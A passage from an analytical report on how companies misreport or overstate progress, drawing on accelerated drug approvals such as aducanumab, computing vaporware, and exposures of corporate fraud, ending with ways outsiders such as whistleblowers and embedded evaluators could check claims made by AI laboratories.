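| Shown to extend life or improve its quality | 20 (43%) | Not counted |

The low proven share partly reflects missing evidence. For 33 of the 90 drug uses in the newer count, the effect on survival was still unknown, often because the trial had no control group or had not run long enough. Randomised trials had found no survival benefit for another 30.

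The FDA converted more uses to regular approval than had shown a benefit to patients. In the 2024 study, nine of the 29 converted uses had improved neither survival nor quality of life. In the newer count, only 25 of 51 had extended life. The FDA had often accepted a second trial that also measured a surrogate. None of the conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on tumour response, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did.

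Some drugs may help patients without extending their lives, but estimates of how often this happens vary. The 2024 study found better quality of life for 13 of the 46 drug uses it examined, whereas Naci and colleagues cite an estimate of under 5% for cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020. The estimates cover different drugs and probably use different standards for improvement.

The FDA got faster at removing drugs. In the 2024 study, the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 years.

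### Aducanumab

In Alzheimer's disease, plaques of a protein called amyloid build up in the brain. Aducanumab, an antibody that the US company Biogen developed, clears them. *Public Policy Should Foster Alzheimer’s Treatment Availability* reports that in an early trial, higher doses removed more amyloid, and patients on the highest dose declined more slowly on a standard dementia scale. The trial was too small to settle whether the drug worked. Biogen skipped the usual mid-sized trial and in 2015 began two large, identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE.

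In March 2019 Biogen halted both trials after a planned interim analysis of their pooled data suggested they were unlikely to succeed. That October it announced that a larger dataset had changed the results for EMERGE, according to *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease*. The table also uses *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* for the trials' sizes, *First causally effective drug against Alzheimer's?* for amyloid and *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* for most of the clinical results.

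| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,643 | 1,653 |
| Amyloid in the brain | Fell clearly | Fell clearly |
| Decline on the high dose, compared with placebo | 22% less | Slightly more |
| Benefit from the low dose | None | None |

The drug cleared amyloid in both trials but slowed decline in only one. Two trials are too few to prove that amyloid is a bad surrogate, and chance could have produced either result. But no one could have predicted from amyloid removal alone which trial would succeed.

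Most of the FDA's outside advisers voted against aducanumab, but on 7 June 2021 the agency gave it accelerated approval on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. The FDA therefore didn't have to decide that EMERGE's result was right and ENGAGE's was wrong. The agency required another trial, ENVISION, to find out whether patients benefited.

Aducanumab's first label covered every stage of Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people with early disease. The FDA later narrowed it, according to *Aducanumab: una mirada dos años después de su aprobación*. The drug also carried a risk of brain swelling, which amyloid levels could not reveal. In the early trial, 3% to 41% of patients who took the drug developed this swelling, depending on the dose.

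In April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of aducanumab to patients in randomised trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in January 2024, before ENVISION had produced a result, so nobody had established whether it worked when it left the market. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that the company said it was reprioritising its resources and denied any concern about safety or efficacy.

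### The case for approving early

Some patients will die before a confirmatory trial ends, so waiting for its results would deny them treatment. For them, a drug with uncertain benefits may be better than nothing. Accelerated approval gave people with chronic myeloid leukaemia earlier access to imatinib, which greatly improved their outcomes.

Naci and colleagues estimated how early access to cancer drugs affected the survival of Medicare patients. About 179,000 patients received a drug between its accelerated approval and the FDA's final decision, or by the end of 2020 if the FDA had not yet decided. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 approved uses did not extend lives and four appeared to shorten them. A defender of the programme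 could reply that nobody knew in advance which approvals would help most.

The drug industry's estimates are higher. An industry-sponsored study put the gain at 263,000 years across the United States, but Naci and colleagues object that it excluded 47% of the eligible uses. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found better results in ordinary practice for most of the drugs studied. Most of the researchers worked for the drug company Genentech, and such comparisons are weaker evidence than randomised trials.

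Early approval is much easier to defend if the uncertainty ends quickly. In breast cancer, it took an average of 16.3 months to convert an early approval to a regular one or withdraw it when the drug extended life, and 36.4 months when it did not. Patients therefore had early access for longer to the drugs that did not extend life. Some patients say they would rather wait for proof.

### Declared and misreported proxies

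Accelerated approval relies on an openly declared proxy. The FDA identifies the surrogate, acknowledges that it may not predict benefit and requires a trial to check. The conflicting results of the two aducanumab trials were public before the agency decided, so critics could argue about whether lowering amyloid predicted benefit. The journal article on Study 329, the trial of paroxetine in teenagers, did not mention that its successful outcomes had been added after the original protocol, so its readers could not question the change.

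Reporting a proxy, such as the suppression of premature heartbeats or the share of a laboratory's code that AI writes, can be honest at one time and misleading at another. Before CAST, a company could reasonably hope that suppressing premature beats would save heart attack survivors. Once CAST had shown that encainide increased deaths among these patients, a company that promoted the drug to them by showing how well it suppressed those beats would have been misreporting its value, even if every measurement was accurate.

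A declaration can also fail to reach patients. Earlier studies cited by Naci and colleagues found that drug labels often don't make the uncertainty clear, and that treatment guidelines quickly adopt the drugs without always mentioning it. Liu warned that FDA approval "does not mean that a drug works well or better than other therapeutic alternatives". The problem gets worse when the agency converts a drug to regular approval based on another surrogate, because this removes the status that marked the drug's benefit as unproven and much of the FDA's power to make the company test whether that benefit exists.

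## Vaporware and early product announcements in computing

A computer company can announce a product it has not built without anyone's approval, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a treatment. If customers believe the announcement, they may put off buying a competitor's working product, so the competitor can lose sales before the company has anything to sell.

### Xenix, Windows and Ovation

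In 1982 Ann Winblad, who ran an accounting-software company, asked two Microsoft engineers whether Microsoft was still developing Xenix, an operating system that some of her products depended on. They said it had stopped, and one added, "Basically, it's vaporware." According to ITPro's *What is vaporware?*, Esther Dyson first published the word in her industry newsletter in November 1983, complaining of a "current rash of purported revolutions". She defined vaporware as "good ideas incompletely implemented".

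One announcement often led to others. In November 1982 VisiCorp announced Visi On, which would let people work with several programs at once, and promised it for the following spring. Quarterdeck announced a competitor in April 1983, Microsoft announced Windows that autumn, and the start-up Ovation Technologies announced a product in November. By May 1984 only Visi On had shipped, late and with just two supported applications. Windows followed in 1985, 18 months late, and a magazine editor gave Bill Gates a Golden Vaporware award at the launch party.

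Ovation never shipped. Thomas Gregory founded the company in Massachusetts in December 1982 to sell a set of office programs that would compete with Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet. It raised several million dollars, signed a distribution agreement with the computer-maker Tandy and advertised its product as a "great innovation". The demonstration impressed journalists at trade shows, and one industry magazine put Ovation on its cover. Executives later revealed that the program did not exist. The company had created the demonstration to raise money to finish the software, but it failed to raise enough and dissolved in 1984.

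People called both Windows and Ovation vaporware, although Microsoft had missed a date and Ovation had shown customers a fake.

### IBM and Control Data

Computer companies used early announcements long before anyone called them vaporware. In September 1964 Control Data, a much smaller company than IBM, released the 6600. It cost about $2.4 million and was roughly three times as fast as the previous record holder, an IBM machine. The same year IBM announced a competitor, the System/360 Model 91. Control Data's sales fell significantly after the announcement, but the first Model 91 did not go into use until 1968, at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center.

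Control Data sued IBM in 1968, and the Justice Department brought its own antitrust case the next year. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm recount in *Vaporware* (2005) that the department accused IBM of making premature and predatory announcements about the System/360 line. Control Data settled in 1973 and acquired IBM's Service Bureau Corporation, which sold customers time on its computers. The government dropped its case in 1982. Neither case produced a ruling on whether the Model 91 announcement was lawful.

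The Model 91 was a real machine, and the one at Goddard was the most powerful computer in use at the time. IBM's managers may have believed their original schedule. Control Data also recovered well enough to sell more than 100 of its 6600s. But IBM gained from announcing early whether or not its schedule was realistic, because customers who waited for the Model 91 were not buying from Control Data.

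IBM avoided early announcements during the government's lawsuit and resumed them afterwards. It announced a home computer, the PCjr, in November 1983, just before Christmas, and made it generally available the following March. This suggests that the lawsuit restrained IBM even though the government never won it.

### The buyer's choice

A buyer can reasonably wait for a product that will probably never arrive. Suppose an available product is worth 100 to a buyer today, and a competing company announces one that would be worth 150 in a year. If the buyer values next year's benefits at 0.9 times today's, the announced product is worth 135 today. If it never arrives, the buyer gets the available product a year late, which is worth 90 today.

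Let p be the probability that the company keeps its promise. Waiting pays if:

135p + 90(1 − p) > 100

Waiting gains the buyer 35 if the promise comes true and loses 10 if it fails. If p is the probability that it comes true, the buyer should wait when 35p > 10(1 − p), which simplifies to 45p > 10, or p above about 22%. The threshold is low because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. A buyer who thinks the promise is three times as likely to fail as to succeed, which is a 25% chance of success, should still wait.

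The company can also gain by exaggerating how good the product will be. If buyers expected it to be worth 110, its discounted value would be 99, and they would not wait even if they were certain it would arrive. If they expected 200, they would wait at any probability above 11%.

When the year ends without a product, the buyer faces the same choice again. The lost year can't be recovered, so waiting again makes sense if the company renews its promise and the buyer still thinks it has a better than 22% chance of being kept. After three broken promises, the rival's product would be worth only about 73 in the original terms. The rival suffers more than the buyer, because it has lost three years of sales and may have gone out of business.

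### When false announcements persist

Franklin Fisher, an economist who had testified for IBM, and his co-authors argued in 1983 that truthful announcements help customers plan. They also argued that a company that deliberately lied would lose more from the damage to its reputation with customers than it gained from the lie.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner argued in 1986 that even truthful announcements can do harm when a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose ten offices need to exchange files, and six have already bought the same system. If the other four hear about a better but incompatible system and wait for it, they may gain, but the first six will have fewer offices to exchange files with. Later buyers may also have to adopt the new system even if they would have preferred the old one. In Farrell and Saloner's model, the timing of the announcement can decide which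 system wins. But the model assumes that all announcements are true, so it cannot explain vaporware announcements that a company knows are false.

In 2003, Marco Haan modelled false announcements as a way to keep competitors out of a market. In his model, every firm claims to have an innovation, whether or not it has one, so competitors learn nothing from the claim. Nobody can verify the claim in time, so Grossman and Milgrom's argument that silence exposes weak firms fails here. The same verification problem affects research goals that AI laboratories set with target dates.

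Choi and colleagues modeled when a company would tell customers the truth about a forthcoming product. In their model, a firm develops two products in succession, each of which can turn out good or poor. The firm learns each product's quality before customers do and makes an announcement, and customers then decide whether to wait for the product. If the firm had only one product, it would always call it good, because it profits from every customer who waits. But because it has a second product to announce, it also has to consider whether customers will believe it next time.

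Suppose half of all firms are capable and make a good product 80% of the time, while the rest are weak and make one 20% of the time. Capable firms tell the truth about their products, and weak firms always call theirs good. Customers who know this can learn about a firm from its first product.

| What the firm announced | What it delivered | Chance that its next product is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 68% |
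| Poor | Poor | 80% |
| Good | Poor | 20% |

Admitting to a poor product raises customers' expectations more than delivering a good one, because only capable firms ever admit it. A weak firm would also gain from admitting it, but less, because its next product will probably be poor too, and it earns less from each customer who waits for a poor product than for a good one. It may therefore prefer to lie now. In this example, the chance that the product is good is 50% before any announcement and about 56% after the firm announces a good one, so customers learn a little from the announcement.

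Choi and colleagues conclude that announcements always benefit customers, because customers discount them for possible lies and still learn something. That result depends on customers knowing how often firms lie. The model also leaves out the damage to a company in Control Data's position, because it assumes that customers can always buy the existing product at a competitive price. If the only maker of that product goes out of business because customers are waiting for the announced one, they can no longer buy the existing product.

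### Judge Sporkin and Microsoft

In July 1994 the Justice Department sued Microsoft over its contracts with computer makers and software developers, and filed a proposed settlement the same day. On 14 February 1995, in *Memorandum Opinion*, Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the settlement, partly because it did not address vaporware. Legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that such a refusal was unprecedented.

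A lawyer for some of Microsoft's competitors had given Sporkin self-evaluations written by two Microsoft employees. The competitors stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. One employee listed "QB3 preannounce to hold off Turbo buyers" as an achievement. QB3 was a Microsoft programming tool, and Turbo was a competing product from Borland. The other employee described a plan for "minimizing Borland's first mover advantage by preannouncing with an aggressive communications campaign".

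Microsoft accepted that the documents were genuine and defended the practice as legitimate competition. Its lawyer said that an announcement was vaporware only if no product existed at all at the time, and that missing the date later did not make it vaporware. The government said that an early announcement broke antitrust law only if it was knowingly false and helped the company gain, keep or use market share. Sporkin considered both positions too narrow. He called vaporware "deceitful on its face" and objected to announcing any unfinished product in order to freeze a competitor's sales.

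The two employees' evaluations of their own work are good evidence of why Microsoft announced its products early, but they do not show that the announcements were false. They are also weak evidence for Sporkin's inference that Microsoft's highest officials knew of the practice.

His argument about competition was stronger. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate and the government's expert, said that operating systems were a market with increasing returns, which makes a monopoly very hard to dislodge. Customers prefer an operating system that already runs many programs, and developers write programs for the system that most customers use. Microsoft could therefore keep customers from switching merely by promising a system that would match a competitor's and also run their old programs. But the two evaluations concerned programming tools, where Microsoft was trying to catch up with Borland, so they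 were only indirect evidence about operating systems.

The Department of Justice and Microsoft both appealed. The department argued that the settlement left it free to challenge other practices later. In June 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington reversed Sporkin's decision and sent the case to a different judge, holding that a judge could not reject a settlement because of conduct the government had not charged. The settlement took effect that year. The appeals court did not decide whether vaporware was legal. FindLaw's *Judge Sporkin*, a legal commentary published before the ruling, had pointed out that it might well be legal.

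### Late by accident or on purpose

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao collected data on 123 software products announced between 1985 and 1995. Their 2001 paper, *Truth or Consequences*, found that just over half had shipped within three months of the announcement date. More than a fifth had still not shipped after nine months.

Bayus and his co-authors also modelled deliberate vaporware, in which a company announces a product to discourage competitors from developing their own. Choi and colleagues object that this model assumes lying is costly without explaining where the cost comes from. As with Tesla's missed dates, the delays alone cannot show how many companies misled anyone.

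Software companies can be late for innocent reasons, such as finding errors, redesigning features or waiting for new technical standards. The video-game company 3D Realms announced *Duke Nukem Forever* in 1997 and kept postponing it to add features as computers improved. The company collapsed in 2009 without releasing the game, which others revived and published in 2011 to mostly poor reviews. The delays did not help 3D Realms against its competitors, so they were probably not a deliberate strategy.

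An announcement can affect a market whatever the company intended. *The DVD vs. DIVX Standard War* (Dranove and Gandal, 2000) found that the announcement of DIVX, a rival video disc format incompatible with DVD, slowed the adoption of DVD.

Companies also have good reasons to announce some products early. Developers need to know about a new operating system months ahead to have their programs ready when it ships. In 1987 Gates said that Microsoft announced its plans for such software early for this reason, but did not do so for applications. The programming tools in the two employees' evaluations do not clearly belong to either category.

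### Lost sales and lost reputation

A company that already sells a similar product can lose its own customers by announcing a better one. This is called the Osborne effect, after the Osborne Computer Corporation, which introduced the Osborne 1, a popular portable computer, in 1981. In the usual story, customers stopped buying the Osborne 1 after the company's founder, Adam Osborne, talked publicly in 1983 about the next models, which were still prototypes. The company went bankrupt that year. If the Osborne 1 was worth 100 to a buyer and its successor would be worth 150 in a year, the 22% threshold worked against Osborne's own sales.

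Historians of the company dispute how much the announcement mattered. Osborne announced the Executive in early 1983 and began selling it that April, so customers did not wait more than a year for it, as some accounts claim. Osborne also faced cheaper portable computers from Kaypro and a market moving towards IBM-compatible machines. It was still developing its own compatible model when it failed. The announcement may have hastened a collapse that had other causes.

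Established companies still have a reason not to announce products early, because an announcement can reduce sales of their current products. This risk deters a company much less when the new product would mainly compete with another company's, as IBM's Model 91 did with the 6600.

Damage to a company's reputation is harder to demonstrate. Windows was 18 months late, yet by 1993 Microsoft's main operating system ran on 120 million personal computers. Customers who depended on Microsoft's software could not easily punish the company for missing a date. Some in the industry tried to strengthen the penalty. From 1985 the editor Stewart Alsop published a regular list of overdue products, and in 1998 the largest software trade association included a ban on vaporware in its principles of competition.

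The risk of losing sales gave Ovation little reason to admit that its program did not exist. It had no existing sales to lose, and it would not survive to make any unless it raised more money.

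## Who exposed the misreporting: short sellers, journalists and whistleblowers

Ovation's executives eventually admitted that their program did not exist. Firms sometimes reveal their own misreporting, often after a change of management or a financial crisis, but employees or outsiders usually reveal it first.

### Who finds out first

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. According to the paper's 2009 manuscript, they began with investor class actions against companies with at least $750 million in assets. They removed suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They also removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known that its optimistic outlook would prove wrong, so honest missed forecasts should be rare in the sample. Most of the remaining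 216 companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so these are alleged frauds.

The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had triggered the exposure. In 30% of cases, it was the company itself. The table covers the other 152 cases.

| Who exposed the alleged fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
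| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

The figure for short sellers is generous, because it includes cases where the only evidence of their involvement was unusually heavy betting against the shares beforehand. Journalists mattered more in the biggest scandals, and their share rises to 24% when cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed.

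People with a financial reason to speak were 23 percentage points more likely to be the ones who exposed a case, and those without inside information were 15 points less likely. The clearest evidence on financial reward comes from healthcare, where the US government pays many of the bills. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare cases and 14% of those in other industries.

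Without such a reward, employees who speak up usually lose more than they gain. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. In 2002 Congress gave whistleblowers at listed companies legal protection against retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it had any effect.

### How much nobody finds

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds stay hidden, which a study of exposed frauds alone can't show. It uses the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. After Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, along with journalists and short sellers, had strong reasons to examine these companies closely.

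Suppose 1,000 former Andersen clients and 1,000 other companies had been equally honest before the collapse. Investigators then find 30 existing frauds among the Andersen clients and ten among the others. The other companies must have had about 30 frauds too, so investigators caught only about a third of them. The true share could be lower, because investigators may have missed some frauds among Andersen's clients despite the extra scrutiny.

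The researchers' best estimate is that one-third of frauds come to light in normal times. The individual estimates ranged from 29% for alleged frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts. They divided the share of companies caught by the chance of being caught, and concluded that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. They use "fraud" loosely here, since nobody proved intent in these cases either.

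The method fails if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies. In that case the extra exposures would partly reflect extra misconduct, and the normal detection rate would be higher than a third. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found no such difference.

The estimate covers listed companies, which have audited accounts. Nobody routinely audits a private firm's laboratory results, so the detection rate for misreported research may well be lower.

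### Nikola, Theranos and Cassava

When Hindenburg Research published its report on Nikola in September 2020, it had bet against the company's shares and stood to profit if they fell. Former insiders had given it messages and photographs. Its investigators also found the hill in Utah where Nikola had filmed its truck, and they rolled a car down it. Bloomberg had reported three months earlier that the truck was inoperable when Milton unveiled it in December 2016, but he denied misleading anyone and the company kept most of its value. The dispute over the video ended four days after Hindenburg's report, when Nikola replied that it had never described the truck as moving under its own propulsion.

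At Theranos, the people with access were junior laboratory staff. In 2014, Tyler Shultz complained to New York's health department under a false name about the company's proficiency testing. The journalist John Carreyrou got his first tip in early 2015 from a pathologist who blogged, then found former employees who could confirm it. Erika Cheung wrote to federal laboratory regulators that September, and their inspection produced evidence that Theranos could not dismiss as a journalist's mistake. After the company accused Shultz of leaking secrets, his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers.

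The critics of Cassava Sciences, a Texas drug company, worked largely from published research. Its experimental Alzheimer's pill, simufilam, was based on work by Hoau-Yan Wang, a professor at the City University of New York. In September 2020 the company announced that the drug had improved biological signs of Alzheimer's in a mid-sized trial. In August 2021 a lawyer for two scientists, David Bredt and Geoffrey Pitt, petitioned the FDA to halt the drug's trials, arguing that images in Wang's papers showed signs of manipulation. Both scientists had bet against Cassava's shares. The company denied the accusations and pointed to the critics' financial motive.

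The FDA rejected the petition in February 2022 because it was the wrong procedure for requesting an investigation, which left the accusation unresolved. A university committee later accused Wang of serious misconduct in record-keeping, but without his original data it could not establish whether he had manipulated the images.

In September 2024 Cassava agreed to pay $40 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The SEC alleged that Wang had learned which treatment some patients received and manipulated the trial results. It also alleged that Cassava had failed to disclose that the full data showed no improvement in patients' memory for events. A grand jury had indicted Wang that June on charges of defrauding the government of research grants. Wang denied the charges, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025, so no court has found fraud.

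Simufilam did no better than placebo in two large trials, whose results came out in November 2024 and March 2025, and Cassava abandoned it for Alzheimer's. Those results do not prove that anyone manipulated the earlier data, since most experimental Alzheimer's drugs fail.

| | First misleading claim | Exposure | Delay | Evidence that ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola | December 2016 | September 2020 | 45 months | The company's own reply about the video |
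| Theranos | 2010, to Walgreens | October 2015 | About five years | Federal inspection of the laboratory |
| Cassava | September 2020, as the SEC alleged | August 2021 | 11 months | Two large trials, for the drug only |

The delays depended partly on when someone could profit from exposing the company. Cassava's shares were already listed when it made its claim. Nikola's were not listed until June 2020, and Hindenburg published its report three months later. Theranos never listed its shares, so no short seller had a reason to investigate it. Three cases are too few to prove this, but they are consistent with the larger study's finding about reward.

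### When the short seller is the problem

A short seller can profit from a false accusation. Suppose he borrows 100,000 shares and sells them at $50, then publishes an accusation that pushes the price down to $46. If he buys the shares back that afternoon, he makes $400,000 before anyone has time to check whether the accusation is true.

US prosecutors accused Andrew Left, who ran Citron Research, of exploiting this kind of quick price movement. Left had made his name with warnings about the Chinese developer Evergrande in 2012 and the drug company Valeant in 2015. The Straits Times' *Famed short-seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* gives the government's account of a trade in January 2019. Left bet against Roku, which makes video-streaming devices, and posted at 9:41 a.m. that it was "uninvestible". He then claimed to be "watching Roku from the side", although prosecutors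 said he made $700,000 from his bet that day.

On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Left on 13 of 17 counts. Prosecutors also said that he had tipped off hedge funds about his reports for a share of their profits and arranged false invoices to hide the payments, according to The Irish Times' *Short seller Andrew Left found guilty of securities fraud* (2026). Left replied that he had given honest opinions and had no duty to hold a position for any set time. The Standard's *US jury finds investor Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* reported that some legal experts considered the prosecution aggressive.

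A prosecution witness, the finance chief of a company Left had criticised, has since become caught up in an insider-trading investigation, though nobody has publicly accused him of wrongdoing. Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects* reported in November 2026 that Left's lawyers had asked for a new trial. The judge was due to hear the request on 1 December and, unless he granted it, to sentence Left on 8 December. The maximum sentence is 25 years.

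Andrew Left warned that making short sellers disclose their trading would have a "chilling effect" on truthful information. So far, some short sellers have responded by disclosing more. Muddy Waters, another short seller, used to tell readers that it intended to start buying back "a substantial majority" of its position once it published. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters has added the words "possibly all". With this change, the firm warns readers about its motive without making its research harder to publish.

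Readers can also judge an accusation by whether they can check it without trusting the accuser. Anyone could visit Nikola's hill or examine Wang's published images, but "uninvestible" is an opinion that can't be checked this way.

Hindenburg's founder, Nathan Anderson, announced in January 2025 that he was closing the firm, and said that no particular threat had prompted the decision. Its work has continued to have consequences. According to Law Street Media, the server-maker Super Micro disclosed in November 2026 that it had received an SEC subpoena about matters Hindenburg first raised in August 2024.

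### Who can see inside an AI laboratory

Short sellers cannot bet directly against an AI laboratory whose shares are not listed, and they would struggle to judge its research from outside. Journalists can report on it, but they need sources. A laboratory's own employees are best placed to know whether AI is really speeding up its research.

Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from speaking. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition. Such agreements cannot lawfully stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same rules cover private companies, so an employee who could show that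 a laboratory had lied to investors about its progress would be protected and might receive a reward.

Securities law is less suited to cases where a laboratory hides success, because investors may not have lost anything. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A laboratory that hid a dangerous acceleration in its research could break these rules.

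But SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who measures how much code AI writes may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 also offers no reward. If AI laboratories resemble the companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample, protection alone may not bring many people forward.

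Embedded evaluators could see inside a laboratory without risking their careers there. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised a similar approach, and both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in a White House accord on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

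Anthropic took its first step toward embedded evaluation on 18 September, with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there was no settled way to fund them.

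The arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun getting employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Staff may speak to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

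METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use trade secrecy as Theranos did, because readers would at least learn that something was missing and whether METR objected. Less trusted evaluators have weaker rights; SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

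Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His company sells security services, but his concern about the team's size is reasonable. METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, so it may not check Anthropic's figures on how much AI speeds up research.

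An evaluator with a commercial relationship to the laboratory also risks losing that business if it exposes misreporting, as auditors do. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, half of the auditors who exposed an alleged fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else exposed it.

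## What the cases have in common

The table compares 13 cases from self-driving, medicine and computing to help an outsider with access to a firm know what to look for. Not all of them are cases of misreporting. The FDA openly said that aducanumab's approval was based on an unproven proxy, and IBM may have believed its first schedule for the Model 91.

| Case | Claim | Truth | Technique | What outsiders could check | How it ended | Finding of deception |
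|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's deadlines | Cars would soon drive themselves | Customers' cars still need an attentive driver | Repeated forecasts | Whether Tesla met each date | Continues | No fraud; California found product names misleading |
| Tesla's 2016 video | "The car is driving itself" | Mapped route; drivers took over in test runs | Staged demonstration | Very little | Engineer's testimony in 2022 | None |
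| Cruise | Its car stopped at once after hitting a woman | It then dragged her about 20 feet | Omission | Nothing without the full video | Lost its permits, then its funding | Company admitted filing a false record |
| Nikola | A working 1,000-horsepower truck | It rolled down a hill | Staged demonstration, false statements | The hill | Bankruptcy; founder pardoned | Jury convicted the founder of fraud |
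| Google Gemini | Live conversation | Still images and typed prompts | Edited demonstration | Google's own blog post | Google confirmed the editing | None |
| Nate | AI completed over 90% of orders | People allegedly completed nearly all | Hidden labour | How long orders took | Shut down | No ruling; founder denies charges |
| Theranos | Its device could run hundreds of tests | It ran 12 | Secrecy, false statements | Whether a finger-prick was enough | Prison sentences | Juries convicted both leaders of fraud |
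| Watson for Oncology | Trained on "thousands of historical cases" | Doctors invented the cases | Overstatement, proxy measure | Agreement with their own doctors | IBM sold much of the business | None known |
| Antidepressant trials | 94% of published trials looked positive | The FDA judged 51% of all trials positive | Selective reporting | FDA reviews, years later | Registration law | None on the trials as a group |
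| Study 329 | Paroxetine worked in teenagers | It missed both primary outcomes | Selective reporting | Nothing in 2001 | Reanalysis; no retraction | Guilty plea to misbranding, not fraud |
| Aducanumab | Clearing amyloid would probably help patients | Nobody established this | Declared surrogate | Two conflicting trials | Biogen discontinued it | None |
| IBM Model 91 | A rival to Control Data's 6600 | Not in use until 1968 | Early announcement | Delivery date | Control Data settled | No ruling |
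| Ovation | A finished-looking office program | It did not exist | Staged demonstration | Nothing before delivery | Dissolved | None known |

Juries convicted people of fraud in only two of the 13 cases, Nikola and Theranos. In both, prosecutors could cite many false statements about the present. Most of the other cases involved forecasts, omissions or edited images, which are harder to prosecute.

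### Five patterns and their exceptions

The next table tests five patterns that might mark out misreported research. A case missing from a row is an exception to that pattern.

| Pattern | Clear examples | Partial examples |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline that stays a year or two away | Tesla's deadlines | IBM Model 91 |
| A proxy that replaces the goal | Tesla's deadlines, Cruise, Watson, aducanumab | Theranos |
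| Results chosen after the fact | Antidepressant trials, Study 329, Tesla's video, Gemini | Cruise, aducanumab |
| Human effort hidden behind claimed automation | Nate (alleged), Cruise, Tesla's video, Gemini | Tesla's deadlines, Theranos, Watson |
| Secrecy that protects both inventions and failures | Theranos | Nate (alleged), Tesla's deadlines, Study 329 |

Only Tesla spent a decade setting deadlines that were always a year or two away. Theranos, Nate and Nikola said their technology already worked, so they had little reason to promise a date. IBM delivered the Model 91, though years late.

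Bold deadlines are also sometimes met, so one is not a warning sign in itself. In May 1961, when the United States had only 15 minutes of experience in human spaceflight, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip-maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, about a thousand times as many as it did then, and the most advanced chips came close. Moore's employer sold chips, so he had a motive to exaggerate too. The Moon programme also made visible progress, with an astronaut in orbit in 1962 and a crew around the Moon in 1968. By contrast, the time Musk said remained until full autonomy shrank by only about a year over eleven years.

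Proxies are as common in honest research as in misleading research, and HIV trials could hardly be run without them. The aducanumab and Watson cases differ mainly in what outsiders were told. The FDA said the proxy it used for aducanumab was unproven, whereas IBM promoted Watson's agreement with doctors without any such warning.

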